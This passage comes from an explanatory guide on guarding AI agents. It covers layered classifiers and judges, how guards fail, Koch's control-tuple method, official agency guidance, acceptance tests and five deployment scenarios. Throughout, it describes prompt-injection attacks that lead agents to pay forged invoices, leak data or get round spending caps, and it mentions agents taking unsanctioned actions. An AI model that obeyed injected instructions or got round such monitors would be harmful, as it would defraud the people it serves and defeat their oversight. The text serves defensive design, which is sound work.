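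In auto mode, Claude Code goes back to asking the user after three blocked actions in a row or twenty in a session. This limits how long an agent can keep trying variations of a refused action. By November 2026, auto mode was the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

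### Costs of adding guards

*A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman et al., 2025), a review of 274 papers, found that stronger protection consistently adds delay and uses more model output. Running guards in sequence can limit both if a fast first check settles most cases. LlamaFirewall's scanner for insecure code has a fast stage that takes about 60 milliseconds and a thorough one that takes about 300. In Meta's own use, the fast stage settles about 90% of inputs, so the average delay is roughly 90 milliseconds, compared with about 360 if both stages ran every time.

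Better evidence need not add much delay either. Caper's judge took a median of 3.2 seconds with the report of effects and 3.3 seconds without it. The sealed copy added about half a second for each permitted command. That is acceptable for a coding agent that works for an hour, but probably not for an assistant that answers customers in a live chat.

More guards can also produce more alerts, and staff who receive three alerts about one email may start to ignore all of them. The organisation can group alerts by action, so that each case shows every guard's verdict. It can also log a flag from a single weak guard and alert staff only if a second guard also flags the action or the harm would be permanent.

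An attacker can influence any guard that reads text the attacker can write. Anthropic and Chennabasappa et al. therefore both keep tool results out of their judge's input and scan those results with a separate guard. However, the judge then lacks information it may need. For example, if the agent tries to cancel a job that the user never named, auto mode's classifier cannot distinguish a job name the agent found in a query result from one it made up.

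The most serious objection to layering guards may be that it creates false confidence. A supplier can multiply two 10% miss rates and advertise a 1% miss rate without testing the guards together. Even a test of the whole stack may reveal little about the guards in it. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to attack three Claude models with 72 prompt-injection scenarios, ten times each. No attack succeeded with auto mode on. But only 0.09% succeeded on average against Anthropic's latest models with no permission checks, so the guard had almost no attacks left to stop. The result therefore doesn't show that a similar guard would protect a weaker model as well.

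### When one guard fails

Guards that run in sequence can fail without anyone noticing. If the classifier crashes and the harness treats a missing flag as approval, the judge receives nothing, so one fault disables both guards. While the classifier is down, the harness should send every email to the judge, which is slower but keeps the check in place.

If the judge is down, the classifier's flags should stand. Auto mode's figures suggest that this would block many more permitted actions, since its filter alone blocked 8.5% of them, compared with 0.4% for the full system. An organisation that can't accept so many blocks could queue the flagged emails until the judge is back up. If the rule engine is down, the harness should fail closed, because no other guard in the sequence checks whether the user has revoked the assistant's access.

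A request to a person needs a time limit, and if no one answers in time, the email stays unsent. When Claude Code runs without a user present, it exits at the point where it would otherwise have asked for help.

The mail server's check should work even if every guard in the harness has failed, so it should not rely on the harness to label messages as approved. If the classifier and the judge depend on the same model provider, they also need separate fallbacks, because one outage would stop both. The organisation can test this by switching off one guard at a time and having the assistant try to send a dummy customer list to a test address.

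## How should an organisation choose for a particular agent?

It is safer to identify the harmful actions an agent could take before choosing a guard. An organisation that buys the guard first may write only the rules that the product can check, and have none for the most harmful actions. The steps below are a suggested order of work, not a standard.

1. List the effects that the agent can cause, starting from its credentials and not from its job description. An assistant that a company bought to answer questions about invoices can also pay them if its bank login allows payments.
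2. Find every path to each effect. The same payment might start with a call to `transfer`, a script that holds the bank credentials or a click on the bank's website.
3. Establish the level of access on each path. The organisation may be able to run its own code before the action, use a provider's hook or only see the result, and the level can differ between paths of the same agent.
4. Write down each rule and ask whether software can decide it before the action, using only the information available at that point.
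5. Decide whether the guard should block a violation, ask a person or report it, weighing the unrecoverable loss against the cost of a wrong block.
6. Look for effects that no guard covers. Close each gap by adding a guard, removing a permission or not deploying the agent.
7. Name an owner for every rule, and a person who can stop the agent.

Every new tool or credential adds effects to the list, so the owner has to repeat the exercise when the agent changes.

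### Can software decide the rule in advance?

Koch's method, published in April 2026, is mainly about this question. It starts from a requirement in a standard or an internal policy and rewrites it as a control tuple, a fixed list of seven entries:

$$\kappa = \langle a, x, r, \phi, \delta, \epsilon, o \rangle$$

The table fills in the entries for the rule that Koch's procurement agent may send purchase orders only to approved vendors.

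| Entry | Meaning | Vendor rule |
|---|---|---|
| $a$ | Who acts | The procurement agent |
| $x$ | The type of action | Creating a purchase order |
| $r$ | The resource or outside effect to protect | The vendor record |
| $\phi$ | The condition to check | The vendor is on the approved list |
| $\delta$ | The decision | Allow or deny |
| $\epsilon$ | The evidence to keep | A signed record of the decision |
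| $o$ | The accountable owner | The procurement department |

Filling in the entries reveals gaps. If nobody can express $\phi$ as a fact that software can look up, the rule is not ready for an automatic check. If $o$ is empty, nobody will remove a vendor from the list when the company stops trusting that vendor.

The next step is to use six criteria to rate how well the rule suits a runtime check. Koch gives each procurement rule only an overall rating, so the last two columns offer one possible explanation for it.

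| Criterion | A runtime check suits the rule if | Purchases above 5,000 euros need approval | Supplier ranking must be fair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing of harm | The harm has to be prevented before the action | The order commits the company | An audit can examine past rankings |
| Observability | Software has the facts beforehand | The amount is in the call | Bias may appear only across many rankings |
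| Precision | The rule is clear-cut | One number settles it | People disagree about what is fair |
| Judgement | Little is needed | None, until the approver decides | It is central |
| Reversibility | Mistakes are hard to undo | Cancelling may cost money | A buyer can correct a ranking before ordering |
| Evidence | The log shows clearly what happened | The log names the approver and the time | Reviewers may read the same record differently |

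Koch rates the vendor list and the approval threshold high, and fair ranking low. Two other requirements fall in between. Limiting the agent to the systems it needs depends mostly on issuing narrow credentials, with a runtime check as support. Making every change traceable requires logging during the action, but people replay and review the log later.

A rule can score well and still be too loose. Like the transfer cap, the approval threshold needs a running total in its condition $\phi$, or the agent could avoid it by placing two orders of 4,900 euros with the same vendor.

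The criteria can also conflict. For the rule against emailing personal data to strangers, the permanence of the harm favours a check in advance, but the judgement needed to identify personal data counts against one. Koch gives no weights for settling such cases. The method also requires that the business can tolerate the interruption, which is not one of the six criteria but often determines whether staff keep a guard switched on.

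Koch sends ambiguous or high-impact decisions to a person. That is reasonable for a few well-prepared cases a day, but much less reasonable for a long stream of prompts, which causes approval fatigue.

Koch has not tested the method on working agents, so it is unknown whether two teams would give the same rule the same rating, or whether agents whose designers use the rubric cause less harm. For now, the rubric is useful as a checklist that makes a team write down its reasons.

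### Scope before guards

Koch points out that the vendor list is easier to enforce if the agent has only procurement tools and limited credentials. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which six government agencies wrote together, describes what can happen otherwise. A company gives a procurement agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews these permissions only at deployment. An attacker then compromises a minor tool the agent uses, and changes contracts and approves payments through the agent. The audit log looks normal because a trusted agent carried out every action.

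The scenario is invented, but a guard on individual calls would share the weakness it shows. If the policy lets the agent change contracts, the guard will let the attacker change them too. With narrower credentials, the agent could not change contracts at all.

Removing a permission is also the answer when a violation would be harmful enough to require blocking but no enforcement point lies on the action's path. The Frontier Model Forum describes a test that practitioners use for data theft. The risk rises sharply when one agent has access to private data, reads untrusted content and can communicate externally. The mail-and-payments assistant meets all three conditions. Its owner could limit it to mail from trusted senders, give it only part of the inbox, or let it write only to approved recipients. Each option makes the assistant less useful, as the Forum acknowledges. The test also covers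 only data theft, and an assistant that cannot send email could still pay a forged invoice.

An organisation can often keep most of the benefit of an agent by having it prepare an action that a person completes. A procurement agent can collect and compare quotes and leave a buyer to rank the suppliers. An assistant can draft a payment that a bookkeeper releases from the bank's own website. The bookkeeper needs the original invoice as well as the agent's summary, because an attacker who misled the agent may also have influenced the summary.

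Some tasks do not need an agent. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners advise organisations to consider other solutions for repetitive work, including dropping processes of little value. A fixed rent payment, for example, can be a standing order, which an email cannot redirect. If a task needs an agent but the organisation can neither prevent a serious irreversible effect nor remove the permission that allows it, the sound choice is not to deploy the agent.

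### What official guidance asks of each party

CISA (2026), the American cyber security agency and one of the six co-authors, announced the joint guidance on 1 May. The guidance divides the work by stage and names the parties to which each stage matters most:

- Developers design the agent. They give it its own cryptographic identity, build in points where a person can interrupt it, and define limits on its planning.
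- Developers and vendors share the next stage, which includes adversarial testing, checks on third-party components, logging by default and a way to return to an earlier version.
- Vendors and operators handle deployment and operation. They model the threats, set guardrails, isolate the agent, widen its access in phases and monitor it.

The Frontier Model Forum divides the parties differently. Developers are responsible for the underlying models and for work on defences against prompt injection. Deployers can use sandboxes, narrow permissions, monitoring and audit logs. Users decide what to permit, and third parties such as online shops may be able to detect how much authority an agent has. The Forum also lists companies that supply tools and harnesses and describes what they provide, but it gives them no specific duties. This is a significant gap for runtime guards because many depend on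 a hook in someone else's harness.

The two documents also use "developer" differently, which can cause confusion. A company that builds a support assistant on another firm's model does the work that the six agencies assign to developers, but the Forum lists most of that company's duties under deployers. A contract should therefore name who is responsible for each control: who maintains the hook, who keeps the logs, who gives notice of a model change and who can switch the agent off.

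The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), another co-author of the joint guidance, added interim advice on 20 August after several incidents in which AI models took unsanctioned or unintended actions. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* reports that the NCSC urges sandboxing, human oversight and tightly controlled access, and that formal guidance will replace the interim advice. According to Professional Security's *NCSC, comments on agentic AI*, an organisation should first decide how much autonomy to give the agent and how much risk to accept, and add safeguards where the consequences of failure exceed that level. It should also be able to halt the agent immediately and make the agent's traffic easy for other organisations to identify. Identifiable traffic would have helped in July, when Hugging Face knew for days that autonomous agents had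 attacked it but did not know whose they were.

The bodies differ most on which tasks agents should do. The joint guidance says organisations should use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. The Forum accepts that skilled and risk-tolerant users may use them for sensitive or high-stakes work, and asks deployers to weigh security against usability. Its members are large AI developers with a commercial interest in wide use. The NCSC's August advice is closer to the Forum's position, since it asks for extra safeguards where failure would be serious but does not rule out such uses. The joint guidance also includes approval rules for high-stakes actions, so its limit on tasks is less strict in practice than it appears.

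The guidance also differs in emphasis on sandboxes and human approval. The NCSC wants every agent in a sandbox, whereas the joint guidance suggests one where the organisation needs to restrict the agent's actions. The six agencies recommend mandatory human approval at decision-making steps. The Forum also favours confirmation before irreversible actions, but warns that oversight may be illusory if people click through requests. In Help Net Security's *Stop watching what AI agents say and start watching what they do*, Ariel Assaraf, who heads the monitoring company Coralogix, reports that requiring approval for every action on a live system made agents nearly useless during incidents. His team lets read-only queries within an approved scope run automatically, checks reversible changes more closely and reserves human approval for irreversible or far-reaching ones.

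In an August statement about incidents during AI evaluations, the NCSC's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, said that relying on detection alone after an incident "will not be enough" (NCSC). Monitoring is often the easiest guard to install for a closed agent, but his statement is a reason to also add limits at the systems the agent acts on.

Buyers often come across two other bodies, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and OWASP, a non-profit that publishes lists of software security risks. If a supplier claims to follow either, buyers still learn little about which tool calls its product will refuse. The joint guidance refers readers to OWASP for threats to agents and to NIST for its "zero trust" architecture, in which no user or device is trusted by default. The Forum regards NIST's general security frameworks as still relevant to infrastructure, but notes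 that the Cybersecurity Framework predates today's agents. Koch adds that NIST's AI Risk Management Framework sets out goals and responsibilities but no rules that software could execute.

### Acceptance tests

A guard that worked in the supplier's demonstration may miss actions in the organisation's own system, where the agent has different tools and paths. Before relying on the guard, the organisation should run four tests with dummy accounts and data.

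The quickest check is to attempt one action that the policy must deny, such as the test transfer above the daily cap, and confirm that the guard logs a refusal and no money moves. The organisation can repeat this automatically after every restart or update.

One denial shows that the guard works on one path. Assaraf's team also tries to reach the same forbidden outcome through disguised commands, prompt injections and multi-step sequences. To test the cap, the tester could split the payment, make it from a script and enter it on the bank's website. Success again means that no money moves and the record of the attempt is complete.

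The second test compares the guard's log with a record that the guard does not control, such as the bank's statement, the mail server's log or the output of a kernel sensor. A unique reference in each test action makes the entries easy to match.

| Guard's log | Independent record | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Allowed | Effect present | The guard checked the action |
| Denied | No effect | The block worked |
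| Denied | Effect present | The block failed, or the agent used another path |
| No entry | Effect present | The action bypassed the guard |
| No entry | No effect | Something else stopped the action, or the agent never attempted it |

An organisation should explain any unmatched entries, even those that look trivial. Toyoda and colleagues treat them as findings rather than noise. They also do a trial run before the measured one, because a harness writes extra files when it first starts. They record the exact version of every component so that others can repeat the measurement.

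The third test is a dry run on real work, to estimate the false-block rate. Showing with 95% confidence that this rate is below 1% requires 299 permitted actions without a single false block, because $0.99^{299}$ is just under 0.05. Showing with the same confidence that the miss rate is below 5% requires the guard to catch all 59 of 59 planted violations. Both figures assume that the test cases are independent and resemble future ones. Fifty-nine rewordings of one attack would be much weaker evidence, and attackers will look for cases that the test didn't cover.

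The fourth test runs the same tasks with the guard on and off, which shows how the agent reacts to a denial. Suppose an organisation runs 200 ordinary tasks both ways. The agent completes 12 of them only without the guard and 5 only with it, and the other 183 have the same outcome both ways. The agent appears to complete 7 fewer tasks with the guard, a drop of 3.5 percentage points. But if the guard had no effect, chance would produce a split at least as uneven as 12 to 5 about one time in seven. Repeating the unguarded run shows how much results vary when the guard is not involved. The tester should also add planted attacks and count them separately.

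The joint guidance recommends giving an agent little access at first, extending it only as evaluations support the change, and withdrawing it after failures. Evaluation results should therefore go to the owner of the rule, who can decide in advance what change each result would lead to.

### A support assistant with typed tools

A shop's assistant looks up orders, gives refunds and changes delivery addresses through named tools on one HTTP server. It cannot run code, and the shop runs the harness. Everything the assistant does to orders and money passes through that server, so the shop should put its main guard there.

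Exact checks can enforce most of the rules. The assistant may refund only orders that belong to the signed-in customer, may not exceed a monthly refund total per customer, and may change an address only after an identity check. The harness should take the customer's identity from the login session and attach it to each call. If the model fills in the customer number itself, a prompt injection could make it enter someone else's. An employee handles refunds above a set amount.

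The server should check permissions again on every call. In another scenario from the joint guidance, a support agent relies on permission decisions made at start-up. An attacker who compromises a scheduling component uses those decisions to reach account functions, then moves on to the agents that handle billing and refunds.

No tool rule would stop the assistant from sending a message that promises a discount that doesn't exist or, under attack, asks a customer for card details. A judge can screen messages for such requests, but it will miss some and flag some harmless messages. Tool rules also let through refunds on false grounds if they stay within the limits.

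### A coding agent with a shell

A coding agent can change files, run programs, install packages and publish code through most of the 15 action paths. A list of forbidden commands would leave it too many other ways to do the same things, so the organisation should restrict what any program can reach. A sandbox should limit writing to the project folder and block connections to servers that are not on an approved list. Production passwords and customer data should stay outside the sandbox.

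The harness also needs its own permission rules, because built-in file tools may run outside the sandbox. On Linux machines that the organisation manages, a kernel guard can enforce project rules such as running the tests before a commit. The code host should refuse changes to the main branch until a person has reviewed them, and the agent's account should not be able to change that setting. A judge that checks shell commands can replace most approval prompts, but it should not be the only safeguard between the agent and a live database.

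The agent could still add harmful code to the project, such as a security weakness that passes the tests and that a tired reviewer approves. It can also leak source code through a permitted server, for example by posting it in a public issue. Reading unfamiliar web pages in a separate session, without access to private code, would reduce that risk but would be less convenient.

### A browser agent

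An employee uses a browser agent to book travel on many websites. While logged in, the agent can do almost anything the employee's accounts allow, and the effect of each click is hard to tell from the click alone.

The best protection here is to limit the accounts the agent can use. It should have its own browser profile, without the employee's saved passwords, and compare prices while logged out. The Forum reports that some developers offer this option. For payment, the agent should use a card with a low limit, because the card issuer applies the limit on every website. If most bookings go through two or three sites, the company can also write rules for the web requests that place orders on those sites, as CELLMATE does. On other sites, a judge can pause the agent before it submits a form, and the employee should see the final price and the traveller's details before confirming.

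A judge will miss some risky clicks. An injected instruction could also make the agent type personal details into a form on a permitted site. If the employee's work requires the agent to log in to payroll or banking, the company should refuse that use until those services offer narrower access.

### A managed agent with provider hooks

A company builds an agent in Copilot Studio that answers suppliers' questions and updates their records. Microsoft runs the harness, but lets the company decide whether to allow each planned tool call.

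The hook should enforce rules that software can check well within the one-second limit. Checking that the agent changes only the requesting supplier's record, and never the bank details, needs a lookup but no language model. The company should set the hook to block when no answer arrives, and test that setting. A slower judge can examine the conversation afterwards and raise an alert.

The company owns the supplier database, so it should also prohibit changes to bank details there, in the permissions of the agent's account. The prohibition would then hold even if Microsoft changed or suspended the hook. For alerts, the company can compare exported logs with the database's own change history.

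The company still depends on Microsoft for the context the hook receives and for notice of changes to the service. The agent could also still give a supplier a wrong answer, because the check on tool calls does not cover the text of the reply.

### A closed agent inside purchased software

An accounting package includes an agent that reads invoices and pays them. The vendor runs everything, and the customer cannot inspect a payment before the software submits it.

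The customer should give the package its own bank login, with a list of approved payees and a daily limit that the bank enforces. Ideally the bank also holds payments for a few hours so that a bookkeeper can cancel one after an alert. A monitor can check the bank's record against the purchase orders. The bookkeeper must be able to disable the login without waiting for the vendor.

If the bank offers neither limits nor a hold, the customer should let the agent prepare payments but not release them. If the package works only with full authority over the account, the customer should turn the agent off or buy another product.

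Invoices and contracts inside the vendor's system stay exposed, because the customer can control which documents it uploads but not what the agent does with them there. A false invoice from an approved supplier can also pass the bank's checks if the amount is within the limit.

### The five choices compared

| Agent | Where the organisation can intervene | Recommended set | Main reason | What stays exposed |
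|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support assistant with typed tools | Harness and tool server | Exact rules on every call, approval for large refunds, a judge on messages | All changes to orders pass through one server | False or manipulative messages, refunds on false grounds |
| Coding agent with a shell | Harness, operating system and code host | Sandbox, file permissions, few credentials, review before merging | The same effect has too many possible commands | Harmful code that passes review, leaks through permitted servers |
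| Browser agent | Browser, accounts and payment card | Separate profile, low card limit, request rules on main sites, confirmation before submitting | A click does not show its effect | Unmapped sites, personal data typed into permitted forms |
| Managed agent with hooks | Provider's hook and the company's own systems | Fast exact rules that fail closed, narrow database rights, alerts from logs | The hook can block but has a time limit | Wrong answers, changes by the provider |
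| Closed agent in purchased software | Bank and other target systems | Separate login, payee list, daily limit, delayed payments, monitoring | The customer cannot check calls inside the product | Data held by the vendor, plausible false invoices |
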